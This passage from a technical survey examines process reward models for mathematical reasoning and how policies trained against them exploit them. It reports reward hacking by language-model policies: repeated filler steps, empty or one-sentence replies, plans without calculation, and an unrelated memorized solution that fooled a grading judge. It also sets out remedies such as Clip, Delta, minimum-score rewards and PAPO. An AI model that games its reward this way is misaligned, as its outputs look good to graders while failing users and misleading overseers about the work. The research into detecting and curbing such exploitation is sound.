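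SPRM estimates contributions to success, yet its F1 on ProcessBench was 60.0. A PRM with the same Qwen3-4B base, trained with the final outcome copied to every step as its label, scored 35.5. On OlympiadBench, SPRM located 48.1% of errors but passed only 60.0% of correct solutions. It therefore judged about 521 of 1,000 solutions exactly right, close to the 532 for Zhang and colleagues' human-trained PRM, which located fewer errors and raised fewer false alarms. The two PRMs have different base models, so the comparison is weak evidence about their labels.

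The ablations better isolate the effect of the labels. Training on differences between successive success values gave an F1 of 35.5. The new credit formula raised it to 50.2, the consistency check to 55.4 and the comparison with similar steps to 60.0. But the result depends on how SPRM weights its two predictions, and F1 fell to 43.8 when the prediction from similar steps got three quarters of the weight. Bao and colleagues report results for these settings on ProcessBench itself, so 60.0 may be somewhat optimistic.

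The evidence that SPRM measures contribution is weaker. On PRMBench's category for redundant steps, it scored 52.5, while the PRM that copied outcomes scored 50.0. The gap should be larger if SPRM reliably detected steps that add nothing. SPRM also transferred to programming, where it chose a working program from 32 candidates on 52.1% of problems, compared with 48.6% for outcome copying, a difference of about five of the 134 problems.

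### Which target suits which use

Step correctness is the better target for finding errors. Success estimates score well below human labels on ProcessBench, whether they come from rollouts or an implicit PRM. SPRM shows that a good error finder can be trained on final answers, but only with considerable work to separate each step's effect from the effects of surrounding steps.

Search needs an estimate of success because correctness can't rank the many unfinished solutions that contain no errors. In the RSP experiments, a PRM that estimated success guided beam search much better than one trained on human labels. Adding progress helps when the search can keep only a few prefixes. If the user needs a valid argument as well as a right answer, a correctness model should also check the finished solution, since a search guided by success will keep a false step that usually leads to the right answer.

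Progress is a better training reward than the success value. When Setlur and colleagues used success values as step rewards, the policy's accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. A policy rewarded with a strong prover's success values learned to open every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", a step that makes no progress. But the gains from progress came from adding it to a reward for the final answer, and nobody checked whether the trained policies' steps were valid. A policy trained this way would still earn credit for miscalculating the triangle in step C.

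## How do policies exploit models trained on rollout labels?

A PRM trained on rollout labels gives a high score to a prefix that resembles prefixes from which the completer reached the right answer. The latest step can be invalid, because the completer may repair it, or it can add nothing, because a restatement leaves the completer's chances unchanged. Ding and colleagues point out that the score also reflects only what that completer could do. The policy is often a different model, and reinforcement learning changes both its abilities and the kind of text it writes.

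A policy exploits the PRM when it raises its scores without improving its solutions. Several faults make this possible, and they need different repairs.

| Cause | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the label | A restatement leaves the success value at 0.8, so a score of 0.8 is accurate | Another kind of label, or another way of turning scores into rewards |
| Label noise | Six of eight rollouts succeed from a prefix whose success value is 0.5 | More rollouts or more training data |
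| Distribution shift | The policy starts writing one-word steps, which the PRM's training solutions didn't contain | Retraining the PRM on the policy's current solutions |

Papers often use the same name for the first two. Xie and colleagues count a repaired error as label noise, although its high success value is accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest that PRMs are easy to exploit in reinforcement learning because their scores are noisy, possibly for lack of step labels. Noise can't be the whole explanation, since a PRM that predicted success values perfectly would still give restatements high scores.

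### Why adding up scores rewards repetition

Suppose a policy earns 1 for a right answer plus the PRM's score for each step. The policy has nearly solved a problem, and the success value is 0.8. If it restates its last equation, the success value stays at 0.8, so the restatement earns 0.8. Ten restatements earn 8, while solving the problem earns about 1.

Any step with a positive score raises the total, so even filler that scores 0.1 increases the policy's reward. Even with the reward for a right answer increased to 5, the policy needs only seven restatements to earn more. The policy can also earn both rewards by padding a solution and then answering correctly, so checking the answer doesn't discourage padding.

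Summing step scores can lower accuracy even when the policy isn't trained on them. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used a PRM to choose among eight solutions per problem on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 72.7% when they used the last step's score and 67.6% when they used the sum. Their PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was trained on consensus-filtered labels, so summing can lower accuracy even with cleaner labels.

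When step scores are averaged, extra steps don't raise the reward by themselves, but a policy can still raise it by padding the response with high-scoring steps. Three steps that score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 average 0.67, and adding six restatements that score 0.95 raises the average to 0.86. When *Beyond Correctness* (2025) blended averaged PRM scores into the training reward, responses became longer and more repetitive, and accuracy fell below that of ordinary training on final answers. Rahman and colleagues also found that step counts rose under a partly averaged reward, with a PRM trained on judge labels.

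### A policy that learned to write filler

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, gave an early demonstration of this exploitation with a PRM trained on rollout labels. They sampled 16 solutions to each training problem and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. They then ran eight rollouts from every step, with Qwen2-7B-Instruct as the completer, and labeled the steps by the any-success rule. The policy and the PRM both started from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct.

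During training, the policy received a reward of 5 for a correct answer, plus the PRM score for each step. Its solutions grew much longer and split into many short steps. Eventually, some steps were a single word or an emoji.

In one example, the policy must find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its first step is "Understand pattern", which scores 0.98. It then writes "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Establish formula" (0.96), without finding a pattern or writing a formula. Much later, it writes an emoji (0.20) and the words "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13). The solution's total reward is 146.42. No step can score above 1, so the solution must have roughly 140 steps or more.

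The high early scores make sense as success values. A 7-billion-parameter completer can still solve a problem after "Understand pattern", because nothing has gone wrong yet. The low scores at the end suggest that the PRM distinguished the worst filler from ordinary steps. The policy still had an incentive to write that filler, because 0.12 is more than the zero it would get for stopping.

The next table gives accuracy on MATH. Every run with a PRM or an ORM also used the reward for a right answer.

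| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Right answer only | 30.6% |
| With an ORM | 30.6% |
| With PRM scores | 11.2% after one epoch |
| With normalized PRM scores | 29.7% after two epochs, 12.4% after five |
| With Clip | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Training on PRM scores cut the policy's accuracy by more than half. Normalizing the scores only delayed the collapse. The ORM neither helped nor hurt, probably because it estimates what the answer checker already measures exactly.

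Gao and colleagues confirmed the incentive without training a policy. They took a model's solution to one problem and inserted either meaningless steps, such as "Step done", or copies of a step from the middle. Both versions got a higher total reward than the original. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step didn't prevent this. Dividing the total by the number of steps could still favor a solution that repeated its final sentence enough times.

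### What Clip and Delta change

Clip and Delta are the two remedies that Gao and colleagues proposed. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. If sₖ is the PRM's score for step k, the reward is

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.7, a restatement that scores 0.8 adds nothing to the reward, even if the policy repeats it ten times. The word "ready", which scores 0.12, reduces the reward by 0.58.

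Delta leaves the scores as they are but subtracts the next step's score from each one. In a solution of K steps, the reward for step k is

$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ s_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no PRM reward because the answer checker already covers it. Adding the rewards from step k onward gives

$$(s_k - s_{k+1}) + (s_{k+1} - s_{k+2}) + \dots + (s_{K-2} - s_{K-1}) + s_{K-1} = s_k$$

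Every score after sₖ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. From the first step, the PRM rewards add up to s₁, which is at most 1 however long the solution is. Ten restatements now earn 0.8 in total instead of 8. (Delta is not a progress reward, which would subtract the previous step's score.)

The following invented solutions show what each remedy does, again with a threshold of 0.7 and a reward of 1 for a right answer.

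| Solution | Sum | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps at 0.9, right answer | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Ten restatements at 0.8, no answer | 8.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Four steps at 0.9, one of them false but repaired, right answer | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Under both remedies, the sound solution scores well above the repetitive one. But neither remedy distinguishes the sound solution from the one with a false step, because the PRM gives the false step the same score as a sound step.

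Delta also leaves a subtler opening. The deduction for a high-scoring step falls on the step before it, so the step itself keeps its full score. Gao and colleagues derive the resulting update, in which the weight on each step before the last is

$$\alpha\, s_k + \text{reward for a right answer}$$

where α sets the weight of the PRM. At any given prefix, training therefore still favors the next step with the highest score. Suppose a restatement would score 0.95 and a necessary but difficult step 0.70. With α at 1 and a right answer worth 5, as in the experiments, the restatement is favored unless it lowers the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. The policy can no longer gain by accumulating filler, but it can gain by choosing safe steps over useful ones.

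Clip never gives a step a positive reward, so each step can only lower the total process reward or leave it unchanged. A policy could respond by skipping steps or merging several into one. Clip also doesn't penalize a false step that scores above the threshold.

The remedies prevented the collapse but improved accuracy little over training on right answers alone. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using both remedies changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the model always wrote its most probable next token. With ordinary random sampling, the gain was 0.4 to 1.8 points. Gao and colleagues measured only final answers, not whether the reasoning became more valid. Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with a minimum, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes as a more robust way to use PRM scores.

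### When the score rises and success falls

A policy can exploit a PRM even when the PRM's scores aren't added up. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The policy and the PRM were both 3-billion-parameter Llama models. The policy attempted the training tasks many times, and each action's label was the average result of all the attempts that took that action in the same situation. Many situations came up only once, so some labels came from a single attempt.

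The PRM then scored pairs of responses to the same situation, and training made the higher-scoring response more likely. Longer attempts received no extra reward. With a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate peaked at 82% and fell to 70% after about 400 training steps, while the average PRM score on validation tasks rose throughout.

The meaning of the label is an unlikely cause here, because the label estimated the chance of completing the task, which was the goal. If the scores had been accurate, small updates toward higher-scoring actions should have raised the success rate. The scores must have become inaccurate for the actions that the policy learned to prefer, through label noise, distribution shift or both.

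Choudhury suspects that the PRM had too few attempts to learn from. Training penalized the policy for moving away from the previous policy, which should have limited distribution shift but couldn't rule it out. For PRMs trained on 70,000 attempts, Choudhury plots success rates but not PRM scores, so we can't tell whether more data kept scores consistent with success rates. The paper is also inconsistent about which of its main results used 70,000 attempts.

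Another experiment gives better evidence that noise mattered. Training with 10,000 attempts was unstable, and in one run the success rate dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then replaced half of each label with a progress estimate from a reference policy, for which 70,000 attempts were available, and the success rate rose steadily to 82%. But the replacement changed what the labels measured as well as how noisy they were.

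Choudhury also tried to detect exploitation with an ensemble of PRMs, each trained on a separate part of the data. If one PRM's training sample caused it to give an inflated score, the others shouldn't give the same inflated score. But all their scores kept rising, so the ensemble didn't reveal the exploitation. The PRMs probably shared the same errors, which could happen if none had been trained on the kinds of action that the policy was moving toward.

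Retraining the PRM on new attempts worked better. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. Choudhury attributes the plateau within each round to the policy exploiting the PRM on inputs outside its training data. The later rounds also had more successful attempts to learn from, so reducing distribution shift may not account for all the improvement.

### How a larger search can find worse solutions

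A larger pool of candidates in search or best-of-N selection is more likely to contain a wrong one with a very high score, even though the policy doesn't change. Suppose 20% of a policy's solutions are right and score 0.8, 79% are wrong and score 0.3, and 1% are wrong but score 0.95. Best-of-N picks a right solution only if the pool contains at least one and none of the wrong solutions that score 0.95, so its accuracy is 0.99ᴺ − 0.79ᴺ.

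| Candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 16 | 83% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

The PRM is the same in every row and misjudges one solution in a hundred. Enlarging the pool mainly adds correct solutions at first, but later it mainly adds opportunities to find misleading ones.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found a similar pattern when a PaLM 2 policy attempted MATH problems using beam search with a PRM trained on rollout labels. On the easiest two fifths of the problems, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew from 4 to 256 solutions, while best-of-N did not. On the next two fifths, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N.

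Some beam search solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps. The system ranked solutions by their last score, so they could not gain by accumulating scores from repeated steps. Repetitive solutions may have survived the search because repeating a step preserves a high success value, while a new step risks lowering it.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) trained PRMs on Math-Shepherd rollout labels and compared beam search with independent sampling. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution had the right answer. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage beam search gained or lost relative to sampling on MATH with a DeepSeekMath policy.

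| Finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Some of these losses have a cause other than exploitation. Solutions from beam search often share their opening steps, so 32 of them explore fewer approaches than 32 independent ones, even with a good PRM. Coverage under beam search also kept rising with more solutions, but more slowly. A more direct test of exploitation kept the number of retained prefixes at eight and generated more candidates for the PRM to choose from. Performance didn't improve and sometimes got worse.

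Yu and colleagues also examined failed searches guided by OVM, which learns from final outcomes copied to every step. In 77% to 89% of them, the search had at some point discarded every prefix that could still lead to the right answer. They identified such prefixes by running rollouts, so these failures were errors in predicting success, which is what OVM is trained to do. Leaving the hardest problems out of training made OVM's losses at 32 solutions noticeably worse, but changed the PRM's losses by only one or two points.

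### What random error can explain

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model a score as a candidate's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Among n candidates, one is right and has a quality advantage of Δ over the others. The highest score among the wrong ones exceeds their true quality by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), because the maximum of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. This bonus equals the right candidate's advantage when the number of candidates is

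$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

The limit is about 8 candidates if the advantage is twice the noise and about 91 if it is three times the noise, so a modest improvement in the PRM allows a much larger search.

However, in this model only one candidate is right no matter how many the policy generates, so a wider search adds only wrong ones. If each new candidate had the same chance of being right, more candidates wouldn't lower accuracy under this kind of noise, because right candidates score higher on average and a higher winning score is more likely to belong to one of them. Accuracy would then fall only if there were another kind of error, such as the rare wrong solutions that reliably score 0.95 in the example above.

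Dalal and colleagues' own experiments show that a rollout-trained PRM can still be useful in a small search. They used the original Math-Shepherd PRM on 5,975 questions from mathematics, science, medicine and logic. Increasing the number of retained prefixes from one to four, with up to 16 candidates per step, raised accuracy for all three policies:

| Policy | One prefix | Four prefixes |
|---|---|---|
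| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 75.1% |

They didn't test wider searches because of the cost, so these results don't conflict with declines at larger budgets.

Selection with a rollout-trained PRM can also lower accuracy at a small N. Xie and colleagues used one to choose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on four tests. Its choices averaged 71.5%, compared with 72.7% for a single solution generated by always taking the most probable token and 75.8% for the most common of the eight answers. Two other rollout-trained PRMs, from the RLHFlow project, averaged 74.0% and 74.2%, which is better than the single solution but worse than the most common answer.

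*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) shows that the risk of discarding every viable prefix compounds over a long search that keeps only one. If each selection has a 5% chance of discarding the last prefix that could succeed, the search still has a viable prefix after ten steps 60% of the time and after twenty steps 36% of the time. Keeping several prefixes helps, but less so if they are nearly identical and share the same inflated score.

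Their remedy is to keep prefixes that score well but differ from one another. With a Skywork PRM and 64 candidates per step, this raised a Phi-3.5 policy's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 66.4% to 70.2%. Independent noise wouldn't raise the scores of similar prefixes together, so the gain suggests some of the PRM's errors are systematic.

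## Do human or judge labels prevent exploitation?

Neither human nor judge labels prevent exploitation, since policies have exploited PRMs trained on each. Labels of step correctness should remove the incentive to write false steps that score highly only because a completer can repair them. But even a PRM that judges steps accurately will score plans, restatements and opening remarks highly, because they contain no errors.

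### Three exploits of a human-labeled PRM

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It had an F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, about the same as the PRM Zhang and colleagues trained on the same labels. Cheng and colleagues then used their PRM to train three Qwen2.5 policies on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, and the policies learned to exploit it in three ways.

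One exploit was to plan without solving. A policy asked to compute 1/cos² 10° + 1/sin² 20° + 1/sin² 40°, which equals 12, wrote seven steps with headings such as "Convert Cotangent Terms to Tangent Terms". The last step was to add up the results, but the policy hadn't calculated any. High scores for this kind of text are consistent with the labels, since correct steps in PRM800K usually count as good even if they make little progress.

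Policies also learned to put a whole solution into one step. Cheng and colleagues divide solutions at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing them. In one example, it tries to find a median of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. It places the corners at (0, 34), (0, 0) and (32, 0), which makes the third side about 46.7 instead of 32, and gets √545 instead of 30. Because the solution is a single step, the PRM can give it only one score and can't show where the error is.

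This exploit came from a detail of the training algorithm, not from the labels. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline from the reward, so a solution is rewarded only for doing better than other solutions to the same problem. In one version, Cheng and colleagues used the average reward per step as the baseline and subtracted it once for every step. If that baseline is 0.2 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.8, a one-step solution ends up with 0.6 and a four-step solution with 0. Computing the baseline per token removed this bias toward fewer steps.

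Finally, policies learned to reply with only "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all, and the PRM scored these replies highly. A PRM's input is only the prefix, so its score can't depend on whether a solution follows, and PRM800K's labels don't penalize an unfinished solution.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng and colleagues blame the planning exploit on adding up step scores. Plans score well and attempts to carry them out often score badly, so under a sum the policy gains by keeping the plan and dropping the attempt. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the reward credited to step t is

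$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The worst step therefore determines the reward for itself and for the steps that led to it, while later steps get neither credit nor blame. To avoid rewriting their training code, Cheng and colleagues approximate this by reweighting the scores and then adding them up as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

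A low temperature T gives nearly all the weight to the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the paper's setting, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 have a weighted sum of 0.20. The next table compares the two rules on invented solutions.

| Solution | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps at 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Ten restatements at 0.8 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Four steps at 0.9 and a false one at 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
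| An empty reply at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Like Clip and Delta, the minimum stops a policy from increasing its reward by repeating itself. It also penalizes a false step, provided the PRM gives that step a low score. But an extra step can never raise the minimum and may lower it, so the minimum favors writing as little as possible. In the table, the empty reply gets a higher reward than the sound solution.

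When the PRM's scores were summed, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. When the minimum score was used instead, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. But at step 270, the PRM's rewards rose while the share of right answers fell sharply, because the policy had begun to write empty or irrelevant replies. Cheng and colleagues saw exploitation in every experiment that used the PRM alone.

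### Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems

Cheng and colleagues also tried adding a verifiable reward on a random tenth of the problems, about 800. On those problems, the policy earned 1 for a right answer in addition to its PRM reward. The table gives average accuracy on the five tests, and both PRM columns use the minimum rule.

| Policy | Before training | Verifiable reward on all problems | PRM alone | PRM, with 10% verifiable |
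|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The paper reports 49.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the PRM alone, but the five scores average 48.3%. The mixed reward did best for all three policies, and training remained stable. Policies trained with the PRM needed about 30% as many steps to match the verifiable reward's accuracy on MATH-500.

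The table makes the PRM look safer than it was because each figure comes from the best checkpoint saved during training, which leaves out any later collapse. The largest gain is also fragile, because 4.5 of the five points that the mixed reward added for Qwen2.5-Math-7B come from AMC23, a 40-problem test on which the policy solved 33 problems instead of 24.

Training with summed rewards still collapsed at step 25 when a tenth of the answers were checked. Checking didn't always prevent collapse with the minimum reward either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards while training Qwen2.5-7B, the policy began producing long, repetitive responses that contained the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these responses no reward didn't help much, because the policy switched to near-synonyms that the repetition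 detector missed. Cheng and colleagues think the PRM also missed the repetition because its training data contained no such text.

### Human labels compared with a model's own labels

PURE shows that policies can exploit a human-labeled PRM, but it doesn't show whether a PRM trained on other labels would have been harder to exploit. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compared uPRM, which learns from a language model's own judgments, with a human-labeled PRM with the same architecture, base model and training solutions. Both supplied rewards in PURE's training setup, using the minimum rule and three runs for each combination.

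| Policy | Human-labeled PRM alone | uPRM alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed within 50 iterations | Finished all 532 iterations with no sign of exploitation |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred iterations | Finished with no sign of exploitation |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed into empty replies at about iteration 30 | Collapsed into single sentences at about iteration 100 |

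The human-labeled PRM scored replies that contained little more than a blank line at about 0.65. In some runs, the policy later switched to extending the instructions with sentences such as "If you need to use variables or special functions, define them clearly".

With uPRM as the reward, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct sentence and stop. When asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that 2n − 7 must be 3 or −3, and this response scored 0.99. The paper calls this exploit milder because the text is sensible, but the response still doesn't solve the problem.

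The human-labeled PRM improved one policy, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before the collapse, and its main disadvantage for this policy was that the improvement didn't last. The last usable checkpoints averaged 45.8% on three tests, compared with 43.2% after training on the verifiable reward and 47.3% with uPRM.

uPRM was trained with reinforcement learning and the human-labeled PRM with supervised learning, so the two differed in training method as well as labels. As a control, the team used supervised learning to train a third PRM on uPRM's labels for the PRM800K steps. Qwen2.5-7B exploited this PRM too, but by writing its full solution as one long step instead of giving an empty reply. The control and the human-labeled PRM had the same training method but different labels, so the labels probably explain the empty replies.

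The control is less informative about the other behaviors. The paper groups it with uPRM because both policies ended up writing a single step, but one stopped after a sentence while the other wrote a complete solution, which is correct in the example shown. The training method may therefore matter too. The team reports the control for only one policy and hasn't established why the model's labels discouraged empty replies.

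In these experiments, adding a verifiable reward that checked answers on a tenth of the problems did not reliably prevent exploitation. Every policy still exploited the human-labeled PRM, and in one comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, exploitation began earlier with the verifiable reward than without it. The verifiable reward may have helped a little on Qwen2.5-7B, where two of three runs lasted long enough to save a usable checkpoint, whereas the team couldn't evaluate the policies trained on the human-labeled PRM alone.

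A tenth may be too little. Suppose an honest solution averages 0.50 from the PRM and reaches the right answer 60% of the time, while an empty reply earns 0.65.

| Share of problems with a verifiable reward | Honest solution | Empty reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 1.10 | 0.65 |

With these numbers, answering honestly raises the policy's reward only if the developer checks more than a quarter of the problems or gives right answers more weight. The paper suggests both changes but doesn't test them. Even checking every problem isn't always enough when rewards are summed, as the filler in Gao and colleagues' experiment showed.

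### A judge that rewarded answers to other questions

A judge that evaluates the finished solution should detect an empty reply. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used such a judge's scores directly as the reward, without training a PRM on them. The judge, the open model gpt-oss-20b, received the problem, a reference solution and the policy's response. It scored the whole response 1 for fully correct reasoning, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, or 0 for serious faults. Tan, Yu and colleagues call this judge a PRM, although it doesn't score individual steps.

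The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 44.0% accuracy on OlympiadBench in the first 300 steps. Its responses then became much longer, and its accuracy fell to 29.6% by about step 600. Within another 100 steps, accuracy fell to 2.4%, while the judge's scores approached the maximum.

Tan and colleagues sampled responses from the collapsed policy to see what the judge was rewarding. One problem asks for all positive integers n such that n² + 1 divides n! + 1, and the only answer is 1. In all three samples, the policy worked on the problem for 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, then switched to an unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and answered 2. It had apparently memorized an easy solution that scored well and used it when stuck. On easier problems it still gave correct answers, sometimes at much greater length.

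On 500 responses from the policy before this training, the judge's score matched the majority verdict of three human annotators 91.2% of the time. The collapse shows that agreement with people on ordinary text can reveal little about how a judge behaves under optimization. The judge's 8,192-token context window may also have contributed, because responses grew to about 6,500 tokens and left limited room for the problem, the reference solution and the judge's own analysis.

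### Comparing reasoning only among right answers

Tan and colleagues' remedy, PAPO, lets the judge compare only responses that reached the right answer. Their training algorithm samples eight responses to each problem and calculates an advantage for each one, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. PAPO calculates two advantages and adds them:

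$$A_i = \frac{o_i - \operatorname{mean}(o)}{\operatorname{std}(o)} + \frac{s_i - \operatorname{mean}_C(s)}{\operatorname{std}_C(s)}$$

Here oᵢ is 1 if response i has the right answer and 0 if not, sᵢ is the judge's score, and C is the set of responses with right answers. The second term is zero for responses with wrong answers. The next table applies the formula to four invented responses.

| Response | Judge's score | Advantage from the judge alone | Answer term | Reasoning term | PAPO total |
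|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 1 | +0.90 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Right answer, minor gaps | 0.5 | −0.30 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, followed by polished filler | 1 | +0.90 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong answer, obvious errors | 0 | −1.51 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With the judge alone, training reinforces the filler as strongly as the sound solution. PAPO reinforces the filler less than the sound solution, however the judge scores it.

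On OlympiadBench, PAPO reached 51.3%, while training that rewarded only right answers peaked at 46.3%. Part of the advantage comes from problems on which every response is right, because the judge's scores can still separate those responses and an answer reward can't. Multiplying the answer reward by the judge's score avoided the collapse but reached only 46.7%.

Tan and colleagues also replaced the judge's scores with random ones, and accuracy fell below that of training on right answers alone. Rewarding length among right answers gave only a brief improvement, while rewarding length among all responses reduced accuracy to 1.7%. The gain therefore seems to depend on the judge's assessments.

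PAPO protects against exploitation by checking every answer, so it doesn't help where answers are unknown. When a solution reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, only the judge can catch the flaw. On problems that both policies solved, the policy trained with PAPO explicitly verified its work in 47.7% of responses, compared with 22.7% for the policy trained the ordinary way. But a policy can add verification steps without making its reasoning more valid.

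### One PRM, several reward formulas

Rahman and colleagues trained a PRM on their judge's majority verdicts. The PRM reads the finished solution, writes out its reasoning about each step and then gives a final verdict. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to put each step and the final answer between tags, then tried several ways of turning the PRM's output into a reward for it.

| Reward | How the policy exploited it |
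|---|---|
| Final verdict, with no check on format | Added a solution to an easier problem |
| Final verdict, only if the format is valid | No exploitation reported |
| 60% final verdict, 40% share of steps judged correct | Split its work into more steps |
| Final verdict, applied only to steps whose own verdict agrees | Wrote more steps, unless the reward penalized step count |
| 80% final verdict, 20% step rewards divided by the number of steps | Put everything into one step, unless the reward penalized this |

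Without a format check, the policy attempted the given problem and then added an unrelated one that it could solve. The PRM accepted the combined text. Rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to nearly zero. This exploit resembles the filler that Tan and colleagues found with a different judge. Rahman and colleagues prevented the exploit by requiring exactly one answer and no text after it.

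When the reward included the share of correct steps, a solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, because the policy spread simple arithmetic over several steps. If the PRM rejects two steps in each version, the share of correct steps rises from 89% to 95%, which adds only about 0.02 to the reward. But training compares solutions to the same problem, so when they all get the same final verdict, even a small difference in reward determines which one it reinforces.

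The version that applied the verdict selectively was supposed to protect correct steps in failed solutions and withhold credit from wrong steps in successful ones. But as solutions grew longer, the PRM flagged few of their steps as wrong, so a long solution that passed earned credit for nearly every step, and one that failed lost credit for only a few.

Dividing by the number of steps had the opposite effect. Each correct step in a solution of K steps earned 1/K and each wrong step lost 1/K, so nine correct steps and one wrong one earned 0.8. If the policy put the same work inside one pair of tags, the PRM usually marked the first part it read as correct, and the step earned 1.

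Using the plain verdict with a format check as the reward did not lead to any of these exploits. The policy averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% after training on a verifiable reward. A judge-trained PRM can therefore make a training run useful without known answers. But this reward did not use the individual step verdicts, and Rahman and colleagues don't show that it would keep working over longer training.

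### Predicting success and finding the first error

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) compared two PRMs with different targets by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against each on problems from the 2024 AIME. One was Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which the paper describes as predicting success. The other was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Zhang and colleagues' consensus-filtered PRM, which locates the first error. The paper doesn't explain how Skywork's developers labeled the training steps, so the Skywork results can't count as evidence about rollout labels.

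With the Skywork PRM, the policy wrote elaborate solutions, and its reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rephrasing reduced it to 0.472. They attribute the lost 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style. Rephrasing ordinary solutions changed a larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average, so the drop was probably not a general effect of rewording. The policy solved so few problems that the other 57% wasn't evidence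 of better mathematics either.

Tests of 7-billion-parameter versions of the two PRMs on existing solutions suggest why they were exploited in different ways. Inserting an unjustified assumption into a solution lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.78 on average and Skywork's by 0.15. A PRM that predicts success might well still give a high score after such an assumption, since later steps don't have to use it. But removing the question lowered the Qwen PRM's score by only 0.07. A PRM whose score barely changes when the question is missing is unlikely to mark down a sentence that would fit any question. The smaller Skywork PRM was also much easier than the Qwen PRM to fool with irrelevant inserted text.

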